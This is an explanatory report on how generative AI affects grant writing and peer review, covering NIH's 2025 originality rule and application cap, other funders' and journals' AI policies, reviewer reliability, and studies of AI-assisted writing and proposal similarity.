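# Generative AI in grant writing and peer review: effects on how research is selected

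## How research is selected, and what language models change

Research funders, journals and scientific conferences receive more work than they can support or publish. They choose mainly by peer review, in which other specialists in the field assess the work and advise whether to accept it. Peer review influences how large sums are spent. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, spends around $50 billion a year, about 80% of it through competitive grants, as Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues note in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026).

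Language models (LLMs) are systems trained on large amounts of text that write, edit and summarize on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, applicants and authors have used them to draft proposals and papers, and reviewers have used them to write reviews, sometimes against the rules. A few funders and conferences now also use models to assess submissions. Some of the resulting text is machine-written, meaning that a model composed the content, and some is only AI-polished, meaning that a person wrote the content and a model edited the grammar and flow.

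### From submission to decision

NIH reviews applications in two stages, according to its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). In the first, each application goes to a group of scientists, at least three of whom read it closely, write critiques and give it a preliminary score from 1 to 9. The group normally discusses only the top half or so of the applications, and the rest are removed before full review in a step called triage. After discussing an application, every member scores it, including those who wrote no critique, and NIH averages the scores. In the second stage, NIH staff weigh the score and critiques against their institute's priorities and propose a funding plan, from which the institute's leaders make the awards.

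After triage, NIH review groups now discuss only about a third of applications. NIH cut the share when a lapse in government funding in autumn 2025 left it with a backlog of review meetings, and it has kept the cut because of the number of applications. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports that one round already had more than 35,000, against a previous record of 33,640. The middle third are now labelled "competitive but not discussed". They get written critiques but no overall score, and staff can still recommend them for funding, according to NIH's *My Application Was Scored as "Competitive But Not Discussed" During Review* (2026).

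A journal editor reads each submission first and may reject it without review, which is called desk rejection. Otherwise the editor recruits reviewers and decides based on their reports. At one public-health journal with an annual quota, the editor-in-chief could at times send only 3% to 10% of expected submissions to reviewers, according to *Desk Rejection Decisions*. Rejected authors usually try the next journal, so one paper can take up the time of two or three sets of reviewers.

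Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, publish mainly at annual conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR, where full papers compete for places. Several reviewers score each paper, the authors respond in a written rebuttal, and the reviewers discuss the paper. An area chair, a senior committee member who oversees the paper's reviews, then recommends a decision. Submissions to ICLR grew from 489 in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, by Huang's count in *The Review Lottery* (2026). Volunteers alone cannot review that many papers, so conferences often require authors to review, and reviewers may well be competing with the people whose papers they score.

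All these procedures aim to direct scarce money, journal space and attention to the best work without placing too great a burden on applicants and reviewers. Authors do some of the sorting themselves before review begins, because they have a fair idea of how good their own work is. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) point out in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* that accurate reviewing leads authors to keep their weaker papers away from the top journals.

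Selection has integrity when the people named on an application did the thinking in it, each reviewer reaches their own judgement, reviewers keep unpublished ideas confidential, and better work is more likely to be selected. Reviewers may breach confidentiality just by pasting an application into a commercial chatbot. The last condition was in doubt long before language models.

### How far reviewers agree

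Hesselberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. They measured reliability as an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than differences between reviewers or chance. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging several reviews raises reliability. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviews has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so four or five reviews at *r* = 0.18 give about 0.50. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, the most reliable funder would need 8 reviewers per application and the least reliable would need 14.

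Replacing harsh or sloppy reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement, since reviewers' stable personal habits accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in it. Outside experts chosen for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

Some disagreement between reviewers is useful, because two specialists may spot different flaws and a panel that always agreed might share the same blind spots. Low reliability figures can also result from the sample. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports that earlier studies of grant review found reliabilities from 0.00 to 0.50 for several reviewers together, but that some covered only a narrow band of applications, such as the top 18%, which differ little in quality.

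NeurIPS has twice tested directly whether two committees would make the same decisions about the same papers. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (26%) in 2014 and 203 of 882 (23%) in 2021. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If both committees had chosen papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rates, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Huang, who reports both experiments, estimates from public scores that two ICLR committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. His method, if anything, overstates how consistent reviewers are. According to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), independent reviewers who compare two papers rank them the same way 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

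### Three separate worries

Critics of language models in research selection tend to run three complaints together, though each can occur without the other two.

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of ideas or judgements, not of wording. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, give the reason to expect it: models learn from published papers and records of funded projects, so their suggestions will tend towards what is typical of a field and what recently won funding. This could happen even if every applicant were honest and the number of applications stayed the same. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for homogenization in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and mostly did not find it. They measured topic diversity by how little the terminology of two papers overlaps. It held steady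 in mathematics and physics, while in computer science it fell at a pace that began well before 2022. In biomedicine it seemed to drop faster after 2022, but much of that drop disappeared when they filtered out 105 stock terms from licences, disclosures and similar text. Published papers show only a late stage of selection, though, because an idea that nobody funded may never become a paper.

Gaming means raising one's chance of selection without improving the research. An applicant who uses a model to write up a weak idea in the style of past winners is gaming. So is a reviewer who marks down a rival, with or without AI. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) raises the prospect of an arms race in which applicants keep investing in polish because funders still reward it, even after it has become a weak sign of quality.

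Overload means too many submissions for the available reviewers, even if every submission is honest and original. Bergstrom and Gross show how overload can lead to still more submissions. In their model, an author tries a top journal when the chance of acceptance exceeds *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of submitting and *v* is the reward for getting in. The chance must be above one in five if the reward is five times the cost, but only above one in ten if the reward is ten times the cost. As submissions rise, editors turn to less suitable reviewers and the reviews get noisier. This gives weak papers a better chance, so still more authors submit. Bergstrom and Gross did not build the model to study AI, but only the ratio of *c* to *v* matters in it, so a tool that reduces the cost of submitting has the same effect as a larger reward. NIH is under this pressure, and several European funders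 also report steep rises in applications.

These problems also need different remedies. Capping applications per person reduces overload but not homogenization. Giving more weight to past results makes polished text less useful for gaming the system, but it also favours people who already have grants.

### Good writing as a signal

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a difficult act can reveal something hidden about the person who performs it, if able people find it easier than others do. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies this argument to written applications, and it also applies to grants. Writing a clear, well-organized proposal used to take time, skill and an understanding of the subject, so reviewers could learn something about the applicant from good writing before checking any of the science.

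An invented example shows how language models could make good writing a weaker sign of a strong proposal. Suppose that 100 of 200 proposals are strong and 100 are weak, and that 80% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones are well written. Then 80 of the 110 well-written proposals are strong, or 73%. If language models raise the two shares to 95% and 90%, 95 of the 185 well-written proposals are strong, or 51%, which is barely above the 50% among all proposals.

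The research in this example has not changed. The signal came from the ratio between the two shares, which has fallen from 80:30 to 95:90. If the models had helped strong and weak applicants in the same proportion, the signal would have remained.

Something similar has happened with job applications. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, gave some of its workers a tool that writes a cover letter tailored to the job advertisement. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer called back then fell by 52%, while the correlation between callbacks and the worker's reputation score rose by 22%. They found no change in overall hiring. Galdin and Silbert used data from the same platform to simulate the extreme case, in which letters carry no information. In that simulation,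 employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. A grant panel, however, has far more information to judge by than a cover letter.

### The test on preprints

The main test for research itself is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December. It covers 2.1 million preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science). To detect the use of language models, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. They counted later abstracts that resembled the rewrites as LLM-assisted. They also scored the complexity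 of the writing from sentence and word length, and checked which of the preprints posted since 2023 had been published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

On all three servers, papers without signs of LLM assistance were more likely to be published if their writing was more complex. But LLM-assisted papers with more complex writing were less likely to be published than those with simpler writing. The same reversal appeared in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, where the outcome was reviewers' scores rather than publication.

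This fits the signalling argument but goes further. In the worked example, good writing becomes nearly useless as a sign of quality, but it never becomes a bad sign. The reversal may have happened because the most ornate abstracts came from people who used the model's text unedited and were careless about other things too, but this is a guess. Long words and long sentences are also an odd measure of good writing, which a grant reviewer would more likely recognize by its clarity. Publication within at most eighteen months is a rough measure of quality.

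In a second result, which drew more attention, Kusumegi and colleagues reported that authors' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN after their first LLM-assisted abstract, relative to similar authors who showed no sign of using a model. These figures are too high. In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed that the method produces a rise even when using a model has no effect. The more papers an author posts in a month, the more likely the detector is to flag one, so the month in which an author is counted as adopting a model tends to be a busy one. The month before it contains no flagged paper by definition, so it tends to be quiet, which makes later output look like growth. When Renault and colleagues flagged papers at random, they got an average effect of 0.30 on a logarithmic scale, against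 0.36 with a real detector. Flagging abstracts for containing the word "data", "paper" or "find" gave 0.37.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) with designs that avoid the flaw. Adopters posted 17% to 25% more in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, though this comparison has no control group. A deliberately cautious comparison with a control group found a rise of about 7%. They do not claim that language models caused either rise. So output probably rose, but by much less than the headline figures. The dispute does not affect the finding about complex writing, because that finding does not depend on when anyone adopted a model.

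### The case for the tools

The signalling argument depends on good prose having reflected good research, but for many applicants it reflected where they went to school. In the invented example, 20 of the 100 strong proposals were badly written before language models and only 5 were afterwards. If the other 15 came from people working in a second language, then part of the fall from 73% to 51% is a trade-off for giving those people a fair reading.

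Scholars outside the English-speaking world seem to use the tools most. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, examined 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that style had recently changed more among these scholars, especially those whose languages differ most from English. It is harder to say whether they also gain more. In the *Science* study, output rose by about 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, compared with 40% on bioRxiv and 46% on SSRN for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. But Renault and colleagues derive that the spurious part of the rise grows with the share of papers the detector flags, so a group that uses language models more would show a bigger rise even if nobody in it had written an extra paper.

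The other benefit is that scientists spend less time drafting. They can put the saved time into research, but it is unclear how much of it they will, because in a competition for a fixed budget they can just as well use it to write another application. Language models may also help people explain their ideas more clearly and move into unfamiliar fields, according to Qian and colleagues.

Newcomers' success will also depend on what reviewers use to judge proposals once they can learn little from the prose. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, suggest that panels may rely on preliminary data, established collaborations and evidence of delivery, all of which partly reflect earlier funding. They cite a study of Dutch early-career applicants with nearly identical review scores, in which those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much further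 funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, reaches a similar conclusion with a theoretical model. As writing gets easier and checking does not, readers in the model ignore unknown authors, trust famous ones and check a shrinking group in between. Outsiders gain readers only if the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing. Kuhle also cites experimental evidence that reputation affects reviewers. When a paper carried only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, 23% of referees recommended rejecting it, compared with 65% when it carried only the name of the junior co-author.

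## The NIH rule of 2025 and the rules of other funders and journals

In July 2025, NIH issued a notice, NOT-OD-25-132, to address both AI-written applications and application overload. NIH will not consider an application the applicant's original idea if AI "substantially developed" all or any section of it. It will also accept no more than six applications a year from any one principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project and is responsible for it. Both rules took effect with the 25 September 2025 deadline.

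In the version published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, NIH (2025) said it introduced the rule because some investigators had been submitting large numbers of applications. It said it had evidence that AI tools had enabled "Principal Investigators" to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. NIH used the plural, but did not name the investigators, say how many there were, describe the evidence, or say whether any of those applications were funded.

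By a rough calculation, an applicant who sends 40 hasty applications has about the same chance of winning a grant as one who sends six careful ones. *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (NIH, 2026) reports that 13.0% of applications for research project grants, NIH's main type of award, succeeded that year. If six careful applications each have a 13% chance, and the chances are independent, the applicant has a 57% chance of at least one grant. Forty hasty applications with a 2% chance each give 55%. But at three written critiques per application, reviewers write 18 critiques for the careful applicant and up to 120 for the hasty one. Under a cap of six applications, the hasty applicant's chance drops to 11%. In practice, sending many applications helps less than this because a weak track record hurts all 40 at once, so their chances are not independent.

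### Six applications a year

Limits on how many applications a person or institution may submit are called demand management. A funder can enforce them more easily than rules about AI, because it only has to count applications.

The NIH cap covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, and exempts mainly training and conference grants. *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025), a staff memo from the University of Maryland, Baltimore, explains how applications are counted. An application counts against everyone it lists as a principal investigator, but not against co-investigators, mentors or subcontract leaders. It counts once it passes NIH's administrative checks, even if the applicant withdraws it after review. Because the cap applies to each principal investigator rather than each laboratory, a large group with several senior members can still submit many applications by spreading its projects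 among them.

NIH assigns each application to a year by the date of the advisory council meeting that considers it, not by its submission date. *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* (2026), written for staff of the University of California, San Francisco, lists the corresponding due dates. The 2026 allowance covers due dates from 25 September 2025 to 7 May 2026, and the 2027 allowance covers 25 May 2026 to 7 May 2027. Investigators could therefore submit six applications across about seven and a half months of deadlines in the first year, so the cap was looser than it will be later.

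NIH expected the cap to affect few people. According to NIH's *Apply Responsibly*, only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024. If 13 of 1,000 applicants sent ten applications each and the rest averaged 1.5, the total would be about 1,610, and the cap would remove 52 of them, or 3%. These averages are invented, but they would have to be far more extreme for the cap to remove a large share of applications.

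Applications were growing much faster than that. Those for research project grants rose 12.9% in fiscal year 2025, to 62,592, before the cap took effect. Some of the growth came from people whom a cap of six hardly affects. The pool of early-career applicants to NIH grew 11% in 2025, according to an Elsevier newsletter cited by Smith (2026) in *Funding Forward*.

Application volumes have shown no sign of falling since then. Jacobson (2026) reports in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* that more than 32,000 applications were still waiting from the round in progress when NIH reopened in November 2025 after the lapse in government funding. The record rounds of 2026 followed, and NIH expects the total for the latest to grow because it counted applications before the deadlines for small-business grants. The cap could still have worked as intended if it removed 3% of applications, as in the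 example, because a reduction that small might not be visible in the totals.

The growth in applications is only part of the reason NIH grants have become so hard to win. The success rate for research project grants fell from 18.5% to 13.0% in a year, but NIH also made a fifth fewer new awards (8,161, down from 10,265), partly, it said, because it paid for more awards up front. If applications had stayed at their 2024 level, the success rate would still have fallen to 14.7%. The drop in awards therefore explains about two-thirds of the fall, and no rule about AI or the number of applications would have prevented that part.

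### What "substantially" can mean

The rule on originality is much harder to apply than the cap, because NIH has not defined "substantially developed". A section could break the rule if a model wrote most of its sentences, or only if most of its ideas came from one. NIH's wording supports both readings. NIH bases the rule on its long-standing expectation that research teams propose original ideas, but it intends to find breaches with software that examines the text. Three cases show how much the two readings can differ.

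Suppose an applicant writes the section on why the research matters, and a model then corrects the grammar and smooths every sentence. The ideas are plainly the applicant's, but it is less clear whether the text is, since few of the original sentences may survive. A reminder issued in May 2026 by NIH (2026) and the federal Office of Research Integrity more or less settles that this is allowed. It lists using AI tools to "edit or polish text" among the things researchers can do, provided that their institution and funder allow it.

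A methods section drafted by AI is harder to judge. Suppose the applicant chooses the animals, doses, sample size and statistical test, then gives the model a page of notes to write up. The section is original if the rule is about ideas, but not if it is about text, since the model wrote all of it. The rule also applies to single sections as well as whole applications. NIH does let applicants use AI in "limited aspects to reduce administrative burden", but writing a methods section is hardly administrative work. A careful applicant would have to assume that this use breaks the rule, even though many methods sections were never very original and laboratories have long reused them from one application to the next. If the model also chose the sample size and the test, the section would break the rule on either reading.

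The last case is an aim suggested by a model. NIH applications are built around a few specific aims, the main things the project sets out to do. An applicant asks a model for gaps in the literature, makes one of its suggestions the second aim, and writes every word of the application without help. Nothing is objectionable if the application is judged by its text, but it may be the worst of the three if judged by its ideas, because a central part of the proposal came from the model. Some would object that scientists have always taken ideas from colleagues, referees and chance remarks at conferences, and nobody calls their applications unoriginal. This is reasonable, and NIH has not said how it would respond.

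Software that examines text is most likely to flag the drafted methods section, may well flag the polished prose, and has nothing to detect in the aim. It can therefore lead to penalties for a use that NIH accepts and miss the use closest to what the rule is meant to prevent.

### Detection and penalties

An AI-text detector is software that estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. NIH says it will "continue to employ the latest technology" of this kind, but the notice does not name a detector, set a threshold or describe an appeal for applicants who think the detector was wrong.

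How far a detector's flags can be trusted depends on its false positive rate, the share of permitted texts it wrongly flags. If 3,000 of 60,000 applications break the rule and a detector catches 80% of them, it correctly flags 2,400. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 570 of the 57,000 permitted applications, so about one in five flagged applicants is innocent. With a rate of 5%, it wrongly flags 2,850, and more than half of the flagged applicants are innocent. NIH therefore has good reason to treat a flag as grounds for a closer look and not as proof.

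If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. Without waiting for a finding, NIH may also disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant. The passage on these penalties refers to "the detection of AI" without the word "substantially", so read literally, it would cover a paragraph polished with AI. In its May 2026 reminder, NIH said it does not plan to raise concerns about responsible use, which suggests that it does not read the passage literally.

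The same reminder lists conduct that NIH may treat as misconduct, most of which can be identified without AI-detection software. It includes passing off AI-generated data as real, altering images with AI without disclosing it, citing references that do not exist, copying substantial portions of text with AI tools without disclosing it, and generating an entire application that may contain incorrect, misleading or copied information. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, for example. Enforcement will probably be soundest in such cases, because the offence is the false statement, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

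Universities now do some of the enforcement. At UCSF, investigators must certify before submission that the application contains their own original ideas and that AI did not substantially develop any section. The certification puts applicants on record, but it repeats the word "substantially", which NIH has not defined, so two honest applicants could use AI in the same way and disagree about whether they can sign.

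Little public evidence shows how NIH has used these powers. In the May 2026 reminder, NIH said only that it had "occasionally observed challenges" with AI tools that affected the integrity of research. That same month Jacobson, acting director of the NIH centre that now runs all of the agency's peer review, gave a long account of backlogs, reorganization and reviewer reform that mentioned neither AI nor the cap. Neither the reminder nor Jacobson's account included the number of applications refused or grants suspended. The rule may still have deterred people, but the rising volumes don't show whether it did.

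### Other funders

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, expects applicants to disclose substantive use of generative AI but does not require them to mention minimal use. Under UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, substantive use includes help with hypotheses, analysing data, comparing literature and generating an abstract. Minimal use includes translating into English, improving the English and cutting the word count.

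Two of the three cases above are easy under these rules. The applicant with polished prose need not declare anything, and the one with the machine-suggested aim may use it but must declare it. Only the methods section leaves some doubt, because UKRI forbids applicants to generate a section "without human involvement". A page of detailed notes surely counts as involvement, but it is unclear whether a one-line prompt does. UKRI's wording is therefore also vague, but only about the heaviest uses of AI, which are less common among honest applicants.

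UKRI also tells applicants that declaring AI use will not affect the assessment, and it forbids assessors to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. Its penalties are at least as heavy as NIH's. It can indefinitely bar someone from applying, end the funding and reclaim unspent money. But UKRI imposes these penalties only after an allegation of misconduct has been wholly or partly upheld, whereas NIH can act during the inquiry.

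The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research mostly outside medicine, was less strict with applicants. In a December 2023 notice, it encouraged them to state in the proposal whether and how they had used generative AI. It barred reviewers from uploading proposals or review records to AI tools it had not approved. Its definition of misconduct, which NIH quotes, covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, whether committed directly or with the help of AI tools.

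| Funder | Applicants | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | No application or section "substantially developed by AI"; polishing accepted; NIH advises describing any use | No generative AI for analysing applications or writing critiques; exceptions for accessibility, agreed beforehand |
| NSF (notice of December 2023) | Encouraged to state whether and how they used it | No uploading of proposals or review records to tools that NSF has not approved |
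| UKRI | Expected to declare substantive use but not polishing or translation; no section generated without human involvement; no use in interviews | Only for refining the language of a review, with nothing from the application entered |

Funders elsewhere have different rules. According to Smith, China's Ministry of Science and Technology, like NIH, has a near-complete ban on applications that AI substantially developed. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across the European Union, lets applicants use AI for early work such as brainstorming and drafting if they disclose it. Smith relays the view in Elsevier's newsletter that most of these measures are stopgaps to slow the flow of applications while funders work out something better.

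### Why reviewers face stricter rules

NIH barred its reviewers from using generative AI two years before it restricted applicants. The main reason it gave was confidentiality. NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) explains that a reviewer must give an AI tool a detailed account of an application to get a critique of it, and that nobody can guarantee where the tool will send, store or reuse that material. Reviewers and members of the advisory councils that consider applications after review must sign an agreement not to use AI this way.

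The rules for applicants and reviewers differ mostly because of whose ideas are at risk. Applicants who paste their own proposal into a chatbot risk their own ideas, and they can decide whether the help is worth it. A reviewer who does the same risks someone else's ideas, which may include years of unpublished work and may belong to a competitor. That person has not agreed to the risk and will probably never find out about it.

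Confidentiality does not justify banning offline models, so NIH needs another argument for that part of the ban. Several scientists told NIH in 2023 that some models run offline on the reviewer's own computer and send no data elsewhere, according to STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*. The clause on uploading in the NIH notice mentions only online tools, but the wider ban covers any use of a language model, including an offline one, to analyse an application or write a critique.

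NIH wrote in *Using AI in Peer Review Is a Breach of Confidentiality* that it picks reviewers for their individual expertise and opinion. UKRI says much the same of its assessors. A funder that wanted a model's opinion could get it more cheaply without the reviewer. Averaging several reviews also improves reliability only if the reviewers' errors are at least partly independent. If all three reviewers of an application lean on the same model, NIH may receive something closer to one opinion than three. Their scores would agree more closely, but that agreement would be weaker evidence that the scores are right.

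Jake Michaelson, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of Iowa, called the ban a "technophobic retreat". Reviewers could use a model to check whether they had overlooked something in a proposal, to understand work outside their field, or to soften phrases they had not realized were unkind. Michaelson would rather have ChatGPT review a proposal than "a lazy human reviewer". The comparison is partly fair, but it does not address confidentiality, and a lazy reviewer might also use a chatbot. Checking for oversights with an offline model is the strongest of these proposals, because the reviewer has already formed an opinion and the application is not sent to an outside service.

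UKRI lets reviewers use generative AI to refine the language of a review, but they may not enter any part of the application or ask the model to understand, summarize or evaluate it. Useful reviews are specific, and a sentence such as "the plan to deliver the enzyme by nasal spray is untested" reveals the applicant's idea even if the reviewer didn't copy it from the proposal. A reviewer who followed the rule strictly could therefore polish little beyond general remarks. NIH doesn't allow even that, because its ban on uploading covers critiques as well as applications.

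### Journals

Publishers agreed quickly that a language model cannot be an author, because it cannot answer for the accuracy and integrity of the work. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, and the journal *Science* both ruled this out in January 2023, within two months of ChatGPT's release. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, did so that May. The rule is easy to follow, but it does not settle how much of the text a model may write.

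In January 2023, *Science* banned text generated by AI tools and declared that breaches would count as scientific misconduct. In November, it began allowing authors to use the tools if they disclosed this and gave details of the tool and the prompts. Springer Nature had asked for disclosure from the start and later exempted copy-editing for readability and grammar, much as UKRI exempts minimal use. Elsevier, Wiley, Taylor and Francis and the ICMJE also chose disclosure. The large publishers' rules for authors are therefore much closer to UKRI's than to NIH's.

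One reason may be that papers and applications can be checked in different ways. A paper reports finished work, with data and methods that others can examine, so an editor can judge it without caring much who wrote the sentences. An application is mostly a promise of future work, and the funder depends on the applicants to carry it out. If a model did the planning, the funder learns less from the text about whether they can.

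Like the funders, journals are stricter with reviewers than with authors, but they differ on whether reviewers may use AI to polish their reports. Elsevier's 2023 policy barred reviewers from uploading a manuscript to a generative AI tool. It also barred them from uploading their own report to improve its language, because the report may contain confidential information too. *Science* barred reviewers from using AI to write reviews. Springer Nature asked reviewers not to upload manuscripts and to declare any help they had from AI in evaluating one. In January 2024 the ICMJE told reviewers to ask the journal's permission before using AI. Wiley and Taylor and Francis have let reviewers use AI to improve the wording of a report.

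### Bans, disclosure and polishing

Each of these rules bans the use of AI, requires applicants or authors to disclose it, or allows it only for polishing text, and some funders combine these approaches. NIH bans applicants from using AI except to polish text, and advises them to describe how they used it.

The case for a ban is strongest for reviewers who would upload other people's work. Disclosure does not help there, because pasting an application into a chatbot leaks it even if the reviewer admits it afterwards. The case is weaker for applicants. A ban makes the funder's expectations clear and gives it grounds to act on obvious signs of AI use, such as an invented reference. But if breaches are hard to detect, a ban puts applicants who obey it at a disadvantage in time and fluency, especially those writing in a second language. A ban on "substantial" use adds uncertainty, since cautious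 applicants will stay well below the unclear limit while bolder ones will not.

Disclosure keeps the benefits of the tools and lets a funder learn how people use them, but it depends on honesty. If applicants suspect that reviewers will mark them down for declaring AI use, they have a reason to say nothing. UKRI tries to remove that reason by promising that declarations will not affect assessment. However, a declaration that cannot affect the decision does nothing to improve selection. It is useful mainly as a record, for instance if someone later questions where an idea came from. Applicants have more reason to stay silent under the NIH rules, because those who follow the advice to describe all AI use may be supplying the evidence for a refusal.

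Letting reviewers use AI only to polish their writing fits the fairness argument best. It gives people who write in a second language most of what they need and leaves the judgement to humans, so it is probably the most attractive rule on paper. But it is hard to say where polishing stops. A reviewer might type "weak controls, overclaims, ask for more data" and have a model turn this into a page of courteous prose with examples. The opinion is the reviewer's but the examples may not be, and the finished page looks the same either way. This makes the rule hard to enforce, as the reviews at ICLR 2026 suggest. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, ran two policies at once for its 2026 reviewers instead of choosing a single rule.

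## Do language models make grant proposals more alike? The NSF and NIH study

Funders and universities normally keep unsuccessful applications confidential, so most studies of research funding can examine only successful ones. Qian and colleagues obtained both kinds from two large US universities and combined them with public records of awards. Their study, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 11 August 2026, is probably the best evidence so far on whether language models make proposals more alike.

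Qian and colleagues found that proposals with more signs of language model use were more similar to recently funded work. They did not show that the models caused this, and their measure is only loosely related to originality in the ordinary sense. The Times Higher Education headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) therefore overstates these findings.

The confidential data consist of about 1,600 proposals to NSF and 4,100 to NIH, with requested start dates from 2021 to 2025. They include funded, unfunded and pending proposals. The public data cover every award that started in those years, about 57,000 from NSF and 74,000 from NIH. The researchers analysed only the abstracts in both sets.

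### From word counts to a share of machine text

To estimate how much of each abstract a model had changed, Qian and colleagues used a method that Weixin Liang and colleagues had developed for scientific papers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes its use on 1.12 million preprints and published papers. The method works because models use words such as "delve", "crucial" and "intricate" far more often than people do, and plain words such as "work" and "help" less often.

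The researchers took 6,000 NSF abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, reduce each one to bullet points and then expand the points into a new abstract of similar length. For each word, they calculated the share of original sentences and the share of rewritten sentences that contained it. They did the same separately for NIH.

A made-up example with a single word shows how these counts give an estimate. Suppose "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of model-rewritten ones. If it appears in 3% of sentences in a new batch of abstracts, the estimated share of model-modified sentences, α, is (3 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 20%.

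With many words, the method calculates two probabilities for each sentence *x*. *P*(*x*) is the probability of the sentence under human writing. It is calculated by multiplying together the human rate for every word that appears and one minus the human rate for every word that does not. *Q*(*x*) is the same product with the rates from the rewritten text. If a share α of sentences comes from a model, the probability of seeing *x* is (1 − α)*P*(*x*) + α*Q*(*x*). The estimate is the value of α that makes the full set of observed sentences most probable.

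For abstracts pooled by month, α was roughly level until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023 at both agencies, though it stayed lower at NIH. Individual abstracts fell into two groups, one near zero and one around 10% to 15%, or one or two sentences in a ten-sentence abstract. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) reports a much higher figure, 89% of open-access biomedical papers by December 2025, but it counts papers with any sign of LLM use, while α is a share of sentences. Its estimate for papers with a US first author was also much lower, at 39% for 2025 as a whole.

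Estimates for single abstracts are much noisier than those for a whole batch. In the one-word example, if one sentence in a ten-sentence abstract contained "crucial", the estimate would be (10 − 1) / (11 − 1), or 90%. Using many words reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it. Liang's method was meant for large collections of text, but the grant study's main results depend on a value of α for each abstract.

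α also does not distinguish text written by a model from text polished by one, because GPT-3.5 produced the reference text by rewording people's ideas. It also misses model text that the applicant has edited well. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) raises the possibility that native English speakers use models as often as others but are better at removing the unnatural words. A high α may therefore reflect hurried editing as much as heavy use of a model.

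### Distance from last year's awards

Semantic distinctiveness is how far a proposal's abstract lies from recently funded abstracts. Qian and colleagues measured it with SPECTER2, a program trained on scientific papers and their citations, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts about similar subjects have embeddings that point in similar directions. The distance between two abstracts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

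For each abstract from 2023 to 2025, the researchers averaged its distance to every abstract that the same agency had funded the year before. They ranked these averages within each agency and year and converted the ranks to percentiles. An abstract at the 90th percentile was further from the previous year's awards than 90% of the abstracts from its own agency and year.

This average measures how far an abstract is from the centre of what the agency funds. If *u* is a vector of length one in the abstract's direction, and *m* is the average of the same kind of vector for last year's awards, the average distance is exactly 1 − *u*·*m*. A near-copy of one unusual award would therefore count as distinctive, while a surprising idea about a common cancer might not.

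Percentiles make the results easy to read, but they always average about 50 within a year. If every applicant moved towards the centre by the same amount, no percentile would change. The study can therefore show that heavier users of models are closer to the centre than lighter users, but not that the whole pool of proposals has become narrower since 2022. The researchers got similar results with raw distances, but their regressions remove differences between years, so those results have the same limit.

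### Comparing investigators with themselves

Scientists who use language models heavily may differ from those who do not. Suppose one investigator always proposes mainstream cancer trials and always uses a model, while another always proposes unusual experiments on jellyfish and never uses one. Comparing the two would show that model use is associated with conventional proposals, even if the model had no effect on what was proposed.

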